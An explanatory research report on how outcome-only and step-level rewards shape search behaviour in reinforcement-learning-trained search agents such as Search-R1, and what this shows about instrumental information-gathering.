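# Outcome-only and step-level rewards for search agents, and what each shows about instrumental information-gathering

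## How search agents are trained, and why the reward matters as evidence

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, sending queries to a search tool and reading the results, until it writes an answer. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Some researchers reward only the final answer (an outcome-only reward), while others also reward individual searches for what they retrieve (a step-level reward). Either scheme can produce a model that searches a lot, but only step-level rewards score the searches themselves. This difference matters to people who study whether AI systems learn useful means, such as gathering information, without being directly trained to use them. Most of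 the controlled experiments use open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, and questions with answers in Wikipedia.

### One attempt at a two-hop question

A multi-hop question needs several linked facts, usually from different documents. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an agent trained on final answers alone. The agent was asked for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. It wrote that it needed to identify the singer and searched for "Curious fragrance information". The top passage named Britney Spears. It then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and got a passage with the answer, McComb, Mississippi. It made a third search, for McComb's location, before answering. The whole sequence of reasoning, queries, retrieved passages and answer is one trajectory. A model trained without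 a search tool in the same study wrongly named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston".

Just before its third search, the agent wrote that it still needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is. Jin and colleagues interpret this search as the agent verifying its conclusion, but the agent could also have been confused.

The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information and allows unlimited searches, but in practice the model is limited to four actions. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the surrounding software pauses it, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and adds the top three passages to the text. The model then continues from there.

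Scoring is also mechanical. Exact match gives 1 if the answer matches the reference answer verbatim and 0 otherwise, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi", the answer "McComb" scores 0 on exact match and about 0.67 on F1, because its only word is correct but the reference has two.

Seven public question sets recur in the experiments. Four are multi-hop:

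- HotpotQA, which also supplies training questions for many of the agents
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, which targets the evaluation of reasoning steps
- MuSiQue, which composes its questions out of single-hop ones
- Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so that a single one moves the score by 0.8 points

The other three, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, mostly ask for a single fact.

### From a reward to an update

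In each round of training, the current model attempts every question in a batch several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A rule scores each attempt. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than some baseline. It then adjusts the model's weights so that tokens (words or pieces of words) with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one become less probable.

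Training should count only the tokens that the model wrote. A trajectory also contains retrieved passages, and updating on those would train the model on text it didn't choose, so Jin and colleagues mask them out of the calculation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the mask averaged 0.431 exact match over the seven question sets, compared with 0.343 without it.

The most common way to compute the advantage in this literature is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimisation, which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of trajectories for the same question and uses the group as its own baseline. For trajectory i with reward rᵢ,

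Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take five trajectories with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.4. The squared deviations are 0.36 twice and 0.16 three times, 1.2 in all; dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each correct trajectory gets 0.6 / 0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one gets −0.4 / 0.49, or about −0.82. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by four instead of five. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, do this, and so does the derivation in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026). The figures are then +1.10 and −0.73.)

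*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage of a correct trajectory is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right trajectories. A single success in five attempts gets +2, while each of four successes in five gets +0.5. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, because questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves produce the largest advantages. A search agent's lucky success on a hard question therefore strongly reinforces whatever searching went with it.

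GRPO computes one advantage for each trajectory and assigns it to every token the model wrote there, including the search queries. The table shows this for the fragrance question. The second and fourth rows follow the two attempts that Jin and colleagues printed; the other three are invented to fill out the group.

| Searches | Final answer | Reward (exact match) | Advantage of every model-written token |
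| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious; Spears's birthplace | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.22 |
| Curious; Spears's birthplace; McComb's location | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.22 |
| Curious | Kentwood, Louisiana | 0 | −0.82 |
| none | Houston | 0 | −0.82 |
| Curious; Spears's birthplace | McComb | 0 | −0.82 |

The last trajectory found everything it needed but left the state out of its answer, so the update makes both of its good queries less likely. The search for Curious, which is necessary to answer the question, appears four times and has an average advantage of about +0.20. The search for Spears's birthplace averages +0.54. The redundant search for McComb's location appears only once, in a trajectory that succeeded, so it gets that trajectory's full advantage of +1.22.

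One group is a very small sample, but over thousands of groups, a query that raises the chance of a correct answer should appear more often in trajectories with positive advantages. A query that makes no difference should appear with both positive and negative advantages, so the updates for and against it should roughly cancel. This is how a reward for the answer alone can teach a model to search. The cancelling is only approximate in a finite run, so some useless searching may be reinforced by luck. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions caused an outcome), argues that this noise severely hampers learning in agents that take 10 to 100 or more turns. The problem is much milder with a limit of four actions, so results from these experiments may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

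How much the model changes depends on more than the size of the advantage. For each token, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated it. A positive advantage pushes this ratio up, and in Jin and colleagues' settings the push stops once the ratio passes 1.2. A negative advantage pushes it down, stopping once it falls below 0.8. Their version of GRPO also averages over the model-written tokens within each trajectory, so a token in a long trajectory counts for somewhat less than one in a short trajectory. A separate penalty discourages drift from the original model.

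Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) replaces the group baseline with a learned value function, usually a second network of similar size. This function predicts the remaining reward from any point in a trajectory. Different tokens in the same trajectory can then have different advantages, to the extent that the predictions are accurate. Jin and colleagues trained agents with both methods and used PPO for their main results.

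If all five trajectories in a GRPO group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group's rewards, whether all five answers were right or all five were wrong. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such questions "zero-variance prompts". Tied groups also shrink the batch's gradient when the loss is averaged over all trajectories. *Selective Rollout* (2026) shows that if half of the trajectories have zero advantage, the gradient is half of what the other half would have produced alone.

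When every attempt fails, Huang and colleagues point out, the tied rewards give no reason to prefer a trajectory that retrieved part of the evidence over one that retrieved none. When every attempt succeeds, a trajectory with a needless search scores the same as one without it, so there is no pressure to stop searching sooner. F1 produces fewer exact ties than exact match because partly right answers can earn different amounts, but it still scores only the answer.

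### What earns the reward, and which tokens get the credit

Researchers who find giving every step the same advantage too crude have tried two approaches, changing the reward itself and changing the rule that divides the learning signal among the steps. Both are often called "process reward", although they are different changes.

With an outcome-only reward and GRPO, the simplest case in the table, only the answer is rewarded, and every token gets the same credit. Step-level credit keeps that reward but lets credit differ between steps. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that do this. Tree-GRPO picks intermediate points in existing trajectories and generates new continuations from them. Suppose it branches just after the search for Curious. Some continuations look up Spears's birthplace and succeed, while others guess and fail.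 Since they all share the same first query, the difference in outcome must come from something after the branch. Tree-GRPO compares attempts within each tree, in addition to the usual comparison across the whole group. GiGPO gets a similar effect without deliberate branching. It finds steps in separate trajectories where the agents were in closely matching situations and compares the actions they took there. In both methods, the credit a search gets depends on how the attempts turned out, and retrieving a good document is not rewarded in itself.

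A step-level reward for retrieval gives credit for what individual searches find. In the third row of the table, the search for Curious could be rewarded for finding the page that names Spears, even though the final answer was wrong. StepSearch rewards each search for the new evidence it brings in. Such a reward can also break a tie among five wrong answers, since the searches behind them may have found different amounts of evidence.

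A retrieval reward can be assigned to tokens in more than one way. *DeepSeekMath* sets out a scheme for scored reasoning steps in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a reward for the second search would also credit the first. Huang and colleagues compared adding the retrieval reward to the trajectory's total, which GRPO broadcasts to every token as before, with placing it on the query that earned it. Rewarding retrieval is therefore a separate choice from assigning credit to individual steps, and a method can do either without the other.

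The field's terminology doesn't reliably separate outcome-only from step-level rewards. Zhao and colleagues group Tree-GRPO and GiGPO with a method that does reward retrieval progress, and call all three process reward methods. Zhang separates methods that reassign an outcome-derived signal from those that supply a related signal of another kind, but also classes models that score individual steps as a form of credit assignment. These groupings may not matter much for designing a training run, but they matter a good deal for explaining where a model's searching came from, because Tree-GRPO and GiGPO belong with outcome-only training, which rewards a search only through the answer. A format reward, given for writing queries and answers in the required syntax whatever their content, also needs watching because it could reward the act of searching itself. Jin and colleagues left it out of their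 main design.

### Instrumental behaviour

Behaviour is instrumental when it occurs because it helps achieve something else. Looking up Britney Spears's birthplace is instrumental if the agent does it because it leads to a correct answer. Behaviour is convergent if it is instrumental for most goals, so agents with very different goals might all show it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because they have instrumental reasons to do so. Gathering information is a natural candidate for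 convergent behaviour because knowing more would help with almost any goal.

Both papers are about systems far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter model with a copy of Wikipedia. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) treat the thesis as conditional on capability and goal-directedness, and caution that instrumental-looking reasoning in a model's output does not show that the model has a corresponding goal. The search experiments are also limited because all their agents answer factual questions, so at best they can show that searching is instrumental for that task. Showing that it is convergent would require agents with different goals.

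Another explanation to rule out is habit, a learned response that continues in its usual setting even when it no longer helps. A model can acquire habits under either kind of reward. Counting searches won't show whether this model searched for McComb's location to check the answer or because it habitually searches after reading a passage.

Suppose two models search equally often. One earned reward only for correct answers, while the other also earned reward for each search that found something new. Is the first model's searching better evidence of a learned instrumental tendency, because the searches themselves were not rewarded?

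## Search-R1: searching learned from final-answer reward alone

Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues released in March 2025, is the standard example of a search agent trained with rewards only for correct answers. It produced the fragrance trajectory. Researchers still build on it. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) replicates it to vary the prompt, the reward and the optimiser, and *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) keeps its reward unchanged.

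The experiments start from open Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, which has mainly learned to continue text, and an instruct version with extra training in following instructions. The agents trained for 500 steps on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but not on the other five question sets used to test them.

### How an attempt runs and what it earns

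An attempt ends when the model completes an answer or has used its four actions. If the model stops without writing a query or an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence in the model's voice, "My action is not correct. Let me rethink.", and the model tries again. This counts as an action, just as a query or an answer does. Under the published algorithm, an attempt that ends in an answer can therefore include at most three searches, regardless of how many the prompt allows, and the fragrance agent used all three.

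Search-R1's only reward is the exact-match score of the final answer. Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because their trained model already followed the required structure. Syntax still affects the reward indirectly, since an answer outside the markers earns nothing and a malformed query wastes an action.

The training settings also apply no discount for delay, so an extra search uses up one of the model's actions and some space in its context, but does not reduce its reward.

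Masking the retrieved passages raised the 3B base model's score from 0.262 to 0.303, about half the gain of the 7B base model. Masking also makes the result easier to interpret, because the updates act only on text that the model wrote.

### Accuracy with and without search

Jin and colleagues compared Search-R1 with several alternatives. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software uses the question as the search query and gives the retrieved passages to a model that has had no further training. Search-o1 prompts the same kind of model to search while it reasons. Another baseline applies the same kind of reinforcement learning as Search-R1 to a model with no search tool. The table shows average exact match over the seven question sets.

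| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer, no search or training | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| Search-o1 | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.310 |
| RAG | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, base model | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1, base model | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1, instruct model | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

At 7B, training and retrieval together scored 0.431, compared with 0.304 for retrieval without training and 0.276 for training without retrieval. Prompting the model to search, without training, scored only 0.206, so giving it a search tool and telling it to search was not enough. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the untrained methods all used instruct models.

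The 7B model's gains are also largest on multi-hop questions, where learned searching should help most. In the published scores, the 7B base agent beats RAG by an average of about 0.08 on the three mostly single-fact datasets and 0.16 on the four multi-hop ones. A single search for the question's own words often fails on a multi-hop question because the second query depends on what the first search returned.

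The results were much weaker for the 3B base model. It beat RAG on single-fact questions, 0.476 to 0.426, but averaged only 0.174 on the multi-hop sets, slightly below the 0.187 of the same model trained without search. On Bamboogle it got 11 of the 125 questions right, while the model trained without search got 28. The 3B instruct model did better on the multi-hop sets, at 0.253. The base model may have struggled because it rarely combined two useful searches early in training, which left little successful behaviour to reinforce. The same reward produced useful multi-step searching in some starting models but apparently not in others.

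Scores also depended on the optimiser. The 7B base model reached 0.431 with PPO and 0.350 with GRPO. For the 7B instruct model and both 3B models, GRPO scored about 0.01 higher than PPO. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster but its reward could collapse after many steps, while PPO stayed stable.

### How searching changed during training

Jin and colleagues tracked response length and the number of valid searches for the 7B base model. Over roughly the first 100 training steps, responses shortened sharply while reward rose slightly, which they attribute to the model dropping filler words and adapting to the task. Length and reward then both climbed, and length eventually levelled off. The number of searches grew as training went on.

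Most of the extra length may be retrieved text rather than extra reasoning. Response length includes the retrieved passages, and each search can add up to 500 tokens, so one short query can lengthen a response considerably. The number of searches is more direct evidence that the model learned to search, and it rose even though the reward gave no credit for searching itself.

Even so, the count includes only *valid* searches. A base model that hasn't yet learned to write the query markers reliably will score low at first, so some of the rise may come from better syntax. An average also doesn't show whether the model learned to search when it lacked a fact or simply to search more on every question. Comparing the rise on questions the model could already answer with the rise on questions it couldn't would help separate the two.

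The usefulness of the search results may also matter. In another Search-R1 experiment, Jin and colleagues trained the 7B base model with one, three or five passages per search and got average scores of 0.375, 0.431 and 0.400. With five passages, the reward rose fastest over the first 200 steps and then declined. They suggest that one passage often misses the relevant information, while five bring in noise that may discourage the model from relying on what it retrieves. This is a hypothesis, and later experiments that swap the search engine test the idea more directly.

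### What the model didn't have to discover

The model got no reward for searching, but the experimenters gave it a good deal of help in the prompt. The prompt explains the markers and adds, "if you find you lack some knowledge, you can call a search engine". It also instructs the model to answer directly once it needs no more outside knowledge. Jin and colleagues wanted the prompt to fix only the structure of the output, and it does leave the choice to search open. But it also states what searching is for, so the model didn't have to learn that a search engine can fill gaps in its knowledge.

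Some of the search ability came from the pretrained model. Even before reinforcement learning, instruct models can search when prompted, and at 3B this raised the average score from 0.134 for direct answers to 0.255. Base models had more to learn, since Jin and colleagues report that they fail to follow instructions before training. Reinforcement learning presumably added skill in deciding when to search, wording the queries and using the results.

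The choice of training questions made this skill useful for earning reward. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where a 7B base model trained to answer without search scored only 0.297 and 0.242, so looking things up could help on most of them. TriviaQA leaves less room for improvement, because the model without search already scored 0.539 there and Search-R1 only raised this to 0.638. Training on questions like TriviaQA's might have produced less searching under the same reward.

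Search-R1's model arguably learned to follow a suggestion in its prompt because doing so led to more reward. This is still instrumental learning, since searching was rewarded only through the final answer, but it is a more modest achievement than discovering information-gathering unaided.

### R1-Searcher rewarded retrieval first

R1-Searcher, another agent from March 2025, begins training with a stage that rewards the model for calling the retrieval system, whether or not its final answer is right. The answer starts to affect the reward only in the next stage. R1-Searcher is still often grouped with Search-R1 as an example of outcome-only training. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) lists both as representative of it, and R1-Searcher's own developers call their method outcome-based.

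R1-Searcher's first-stage reward is for making a search, whatever the search finds, so it is closer to a format reward than to a step-level reward for evidence. It is useful because a model that never calls the search tool can't learn that the tool helps. But it makes R1-Searcher poor evidence that searching can arise from answer rewards alone. If the model keeps searching in the second stage, it may do so because searching helps it answer or because the first stage made searching a habit.

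### How developers train deep-research agents

Deep-research agents search the web at greater length than Search-R1, often to write a report. *Beyond Ten Turns* criticises earlier training methods for limiting agents to ten turns or fewer, which rules out complex strategies. Developers have published at least part of the reward for many of the deep-research agents from 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI and Google disclose relatively little about how they trained their research agents. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (2025), a reasoning model graded responses during training against reference answers or, for open-ended tasks, against rubrics (lists of criteria). OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* adds that the company used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, its first reasoning model. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training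 is the Future*, the team argues for setting up training to "optimize directly for the outcome". These accounts fit outcome-only training, but a rubric could indirectly reward searching by asking for well-sourced claims. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* credits its agent's skill to "multi-step reinforcement learning for search" but does not specify the reward.

Liu and colleagues judge that outcome-only reward predominates among published methods, though they count a format penalty as part of it. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives the answer's F1 score if the format is correct and −1 if it isn't. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that F1 is the more common choice for such agents, but its experiments got much better results when a language model judged the answers. *WebExplorer* (2025) also adds a format reward, which covers the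 syntax of tool calls. Its 8B agent's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, rose from 7.9% to 15.7% during reinforcement learning. These 2025 scores are now useful only as before-and-after comparisons.

Some developers do reward searching or the use of evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) describes a deep-research set-up whose reward includes the term min(*n*/3, 1), where *n* is the number of tool calls. Each of the first three calls adds 1/3 to this term, regardless of what it finds. A separate term rewards the agent for citing only sources it retrieved. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds rubric rewards that take citations into account. Liu and colleagues have a language model compare the search processes of different attempts, and add the resulting scores to the answer reward.

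Rewards like these make increases in searching harder to interpret. During the training of *SciLENS* (2026), an agent for scientific research, the average number of tool calls started at about 48, dipped, then rose to a peak of nearly 58. The developers link the rise to the requirement that claims rest on evidence. Because their reward has several parts, the curve can't show how a reward for the final answer alone would have affected the number of tool calls.

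*MiroThinker* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of final-answer reward. Its reward is correctness minus a penalty for breaking the format. After reinforcement learning, the 30B agent interacted with its tools for substantially longer than the version trained only to imitate expert trajectories, and it scored 8 to 10 points higher. The developers also discarded some attempts before the update, including failures that ended early "without meaningful exploration". This filter probably doesn't explain the longer searching, because training on those failures would have discouraged stopping early. The imitation stage matters more, because the agent had already copied long, multi-step tool use before reinforcement learning began, so the reward extended an existing behaviour.

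Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) goes further than Search-R1 in one respect, because its reward makes long attempts less profitable. Only the outcome earns reward, but in a correct attempt of *T* steps, step *i* receives

*r* × γ^(*T* − *i*)

where *r* is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.95, the opening step of a correct five-step attempt would receive 0.81 of the reward, and the opening step of a 23-step attempt only 0.32. The finished agent nonetheless averages 23 reasoning steps and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. Moonshot built many of the training tasks so that solving them without particular tools would be impossible or much less efficient, which gave the agent a strong reason to keep going. The 23 steps describe the agent after training, so they don't measure how much its searching grew.

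The most informative comparison comes from Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no format reward because the model had already learned the format in earlier training. It had also learned to search a lot by imitating trajectories from strong open models, and over a fifth of those trajectories involved more than ten tool calls. Alibaba then ran reinforcement learning with three limits on context, the amount of text the model can work with at once. Responses grew steadily longer with a limit of 64,000 tokens, stayed about the same length with 48,000, and became shorter with 32,000.

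Alibaba attributes this to having selected training questions to suit the 64,000-token model, so many of them needed more text than the smallest limit allowed. Long attempts at those questions were likely to receive no reward, which favoured shorter ones. Response length is only a rough measure of searching, but all three runs used the same reward, and it lengthened attempts only where the limit left enough room for longer attempts to succeed.

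## What happens when the search engine is useless, or when retrieval earns a bonus

If a model searches because searching helps it answer, a worse search engine should change how much it searches, even though the reward stays the same. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to Search-R1. They trained the same model with each of four search engines, one of which returned random passages. They also tried a reward for correct format, a bonus for retrieving the answer, and several starting models.

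### Four search engines

All four runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and used PPO, Search-R1's training questions and the same copy of Wikipedia. They differed only in the search engine that picked the three passages. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, so it can miss a passage that states the same fact in different words. E5, a neural network, converts queries and passages into vectors so it can match them by meaning. Jin and colleagues used E5 with both a fast approximate lookup and a slower exact one. They tested each agent with the engine it had trained on.

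| Engine | Average exact match | Searching during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random passages | 0.241 | Soon stopped |
| BM25 | 0.352 | Gradually increased |
| E5, approximate | 0.379 | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 0.430 | Moderate |

In one printed example, the question is which Hells Angel stabbed and beat someone at a 1969 rock concert. The agent trained on random passages didn't search, assumed the concert was Woodstock, and answered "Manson". The BM25 agent searched three times and worked out that the concert was Altamont, but its last two searches returned a passage about the Rolling Stones' history and it gave a wrong name. The E5 agent searched once, found a page about the killing, and correctly answered Alan Passaro.

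The four search-engine runs probably rewarded exact match alone, although some of the study's other agents also earned a format reward. The appendix on these runs lists no weight for a format or retrieval reward. The exact-E5 agent's scores are also identical to those of Search-R1's outcome-only agent on five of the seven question sets and nearly identical on the other two, while the format-reward agent's scores differ on all seven. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Search-R1-v0.3* (PeterJinGo, 2025) labels the study's released models as trained with both outcome and format rewards, but none of the eleven model names refers to random passages or BM25. A format reward wouldn't have rewarded searching anyway, because the code that checks the format accepts an attempt that reasons and then answers without a search.

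The usefulness of the search results changed between the two agents, and neither the starting model nor the reward explains why one stopped searching while the other searched more. Jin and colleagues attribute the first agent's avoidance of search to random passages not contributing to the solution, but this explanation is probably incomplete. The reward didn't penalize searches, and updates for and against a useless but harmless query should roughly cancel, so the number of searches could have drifted instead of quickly falling. Random passages probably did some harm by using up the agent's limited actions and filling its context with irrelevant text. The agent may have learned to avoid searching because searching made its answers worse.

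The agent trained with the useless engine also averaged less (0.241) than the 0.276 that Jin and colleagues reported in the Search-R1 paper for the same model trained with no search tool. It scored lower on every question set. The useless engine may have slowed the agent's learning, even though the agent soon stopped using it.

The rise in searching with BM25 makes sense if a weak engine often needs several tries. Suppose that each search has a chance *p* of finding the necessary passage, and that the agent stops when it finds it or after three searches. The average number of searches is then

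1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²

which is 1.39 for a good engine with *p* = 0.7 and 2.19 for a weak one with *p* = 0.3. But for a useless engine with *p* = 0 it is 3, the maximum. A fixed rule of searching until something turns up would therefore have made the random-engine agent search the most, and it searched the least. Training must have changed whether that agent started searching at all, as well as when it stopped.

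Some of the BM25 agent's extra searches were unproductive. In the Altamont example, the third query reworded the second and returned the same passage. Despite its low average, the BM25 agent beat the approximate-E5 agent on HotpotQA (0.404 to 0.372) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.370 to 0.287). The low average comes largely from the other datasets.

Jin and colleagues report one average score per engine, which doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. When *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* repeated Search-R1's set-up, the 7B agent scored 0.403 instead of 0.431 and the 3B agent 0.289 instead of 0.303. The gap of 0.027 between BM25 and approximate E5 could therefore easily be noise. The gap of 0.111 between random passages and BM25 is less likely to be, since it is about four times the larger shift of 0.028.

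Even with a good search engine, how much an agent searches may depend only loosely on what the question needs. In the same replication, a PPO agent averaged 1.96 searches on single-fact questions and 1.98 on multi-hop ones. An agent trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, averaged 1.02 and 1.68. Both scored 0.520 on the single-fact questions, so the PPO agent's second search apparently did not improve its score.

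The engine swap is good evidence that searching *during training* depends on whether it helps. It doesn't show whether a trained agent would stop searching if its engine became useless. The random-engine agent had up to 600 training steps to learn not to search. In the Altamont example it never searched, so it couldn't have noticed during that attempt that the engine was useless. It might well keep answering from memory even with a good engine, and an agent trained with E5 might keep searching even if someone replaced E5 with random passages.

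### Moving a trained agent to another engine

Jin and colleagues tested the agents trained with BM25, approximate E5 and exact E5 on each of those engines and on Google Search. They did not test the agent trained with the random engine on other engines, or the other agents on the random engine. They used 512 test questions: all 125 from Bamboogle, 198 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions designed to resist web searches) and 189 from SimpleQA (short factual questions).

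The engine used at test time mattered more than the engine used in training. The BM25-trained agent scored 0.280 on Bamboogle with BM25, 0.424 with exact E5 and 0.496 with Google. The agent trained with exact E5 also scored 0.424 with exact E5. On SimpleQA, the average over the three agents was 0.254 with BM25 and 0.582 with Google. Jin and colleagues describe the gain from Google as consistent, which is true of Bamboogle and SimpleQA. On GPQA-Diamond, however, the averages ranged only from 0.293 to 0.313, and the exact-E5 agent did slightly better with BM25 than with Google.

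The agents evidently learned ways of writing queries and using results that work with more than one engine. But the published comparison covers only accuracy. The BM25-trained agent had learned to search a lot, and it would be useful to know how often it searched once Google was giving it better results. Stopping after one good result would mean it was responding to what it found, while making two more searches would look more like a habit. Its accuracy might have been the same either way.

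### Getting searching started

A base model can have trouble writing even a valid query, so Jin and colleagues tested a format reward. It gives a wrong answer partial credit, λ_f, if the whole attempt follows the required syntax. A right answer in the wrong format earns 1 − λ_f. They tried λ_f values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the best for each model size, which was 0.2 at 3B and 14B and 0.4 at 7B.

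For the 3B base model with PPO, the format reward raised the average from 0.303 to 0.389. Most of the gain came on the four multi-hop sets, where the average rose from 0.174 to 0.308. On the three mostly single-fact sets, it rose only from 0.476 to 0.498. On Bamboogle, the agent went from 11 right answers to about 40. The format reward probably helped most on multi-hop questions because two working searches require more correct syntax than one.

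The format reward also raised the 7B base model's GRPO score from 0.350 to 0.420, most of the way to its PPO score. Across three model sizes, two algorithms, and base and instruct versions, the average score rose in eight of twelve comparisons and fell in four. Three of the falls were for instruct models, which could presumably follow the syntax already, and the fourth was for the 14B base model with PPO (0.479 to 0.459). These results are more mixed than Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the format reward consistently improves performance, particularly for base models.

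R1-Searcher's first stage rewarded the model for searching, whereas this format reward gives a well-formed attempt the same credit whether it includes no searches or three. The format reward made it easier for the model to search successfully, but the incentive to search still came from the answer reward.

Exact match alone was also a poor starting point in a later experiment on a much smaller model, for a slightly different reason. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using three random seeds for each of three rewards. After at most 180 steps, the exact-match agents averaged 0.271, compared with 0.305 for F1 and 0.307 for F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any well-formed answer. On multi-hop questions, 22.8% of the exact-match agents' attempts ended without an answer,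 compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other two. When they finished after two searches, the exact-match agents were as accurate as the others.

The exact-match agents also made the most searches. In the one seed that completed a full pass through the training questions, the exact-match agent ended with 6.2 tool calls per attempt and the F1 agent with 3.4. So the agents with the sparsest outcome reward searched the most, partly because they had trouble finishing. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact matches were so rare that many groups of attempts had tied rewards, which left little to learn from. They didn't record the spread of rewards within groups, which would have tested this.

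In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, 7B agents trained only on F1, which gives partial credit, learned to stop answering because not answering earned the same zero as a wrong answer. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for not answering and 0.1 for not searching raised the average exact match from 0.391 to 0.429. The second penalty gives the agent a direct incentive to search at least once, which makes its searching harder to interpret.

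The starting model also affected whether searching began. Jin and colleagues gave the same training to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is specialised for reasoning, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The reasoning model made few searches early in training. With PPO it slowly learned to search and scored 0.344, compared with 0.434 for the general model. With GRPO its training collapsed and it scored 0.100, lower than the 0.181 that an untrained 7B instruct model scores by answering directly. Jin and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction-following, which kept the model from using the search syntax. A 14B reasoning model did learn when to search, and scored 0.432 with PPO and 0.321 with GRPO. Among general-purpose models from 3B to 32B, accuracy on Bamboogle rose with size, though each increase in size helped less.

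The 3B base model also failed to learn to search when Jin and colleagues trained it on a single question. It scored 0.143 with PPO and 0.134 with GRPO, about the same as direct answering. With 100 or 1,000 questions it learned to search stably, and with 10,000 it reached 0.384 with PPO and 0.379 with GRPO. The smaller training sets gave higher rewards during training, probably because of overfitting. If the model could memorise the answer to its one question, it did not need a search engine, which would fit the result of the engine swap. Alternatively, one question may have given the model too little practice at searching.

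The same combination of answer and format rewards gave mixed results on questions that need paragraph-length answers. Trained on ASQA with F1 as the answer score, the 7B GRPO agent scored 0.504 on ASQA's test questions, against 0.437 for a model trained without search. Search apparently gave no advantage on a second set, ELI5, where the agent scored 0.275 against 0.280.

### A bonus for retrieving the answer

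Jin and colleagues then added a retrieval bonus, λ_r, to the reward. The agent receives it only if its final answer is wrong, its format is right, and the reference answer appears word for word in a retrieved passage. They tried bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.1 worked best at both sizes.

| Final answer | Format | Answer in a retrieved passage? | Reward | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
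| Right | Right | Either | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Either | 1 − λ_f | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | λ_f + λ_r | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | No | λ_f | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus is meant to partly reward a good search that didn't lead to a right answer. In the fragrance example, the attempt that answered "McComb" would get the bonus because it had found "McComb, Mississippi". But an attempt that found only the page naming Britney Spears would not, although that is a necessary first step. The check covers only the final answer, not the intermediate facts that a multi-hop question needs.

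The bonus didn't help. The table gives average exact match, with the format reward active throughout.

| Model and algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3B base, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B base, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B base, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B base, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The first change, a drop of 0.049, is the only one larger than the shifts of 0.014 and 0.028 seen when Search-R1 was rerun, and the score fell on all seven question sets. The other three changes are small enough to be noise. The bonus never produced a clear gain, even with the best of three weights.

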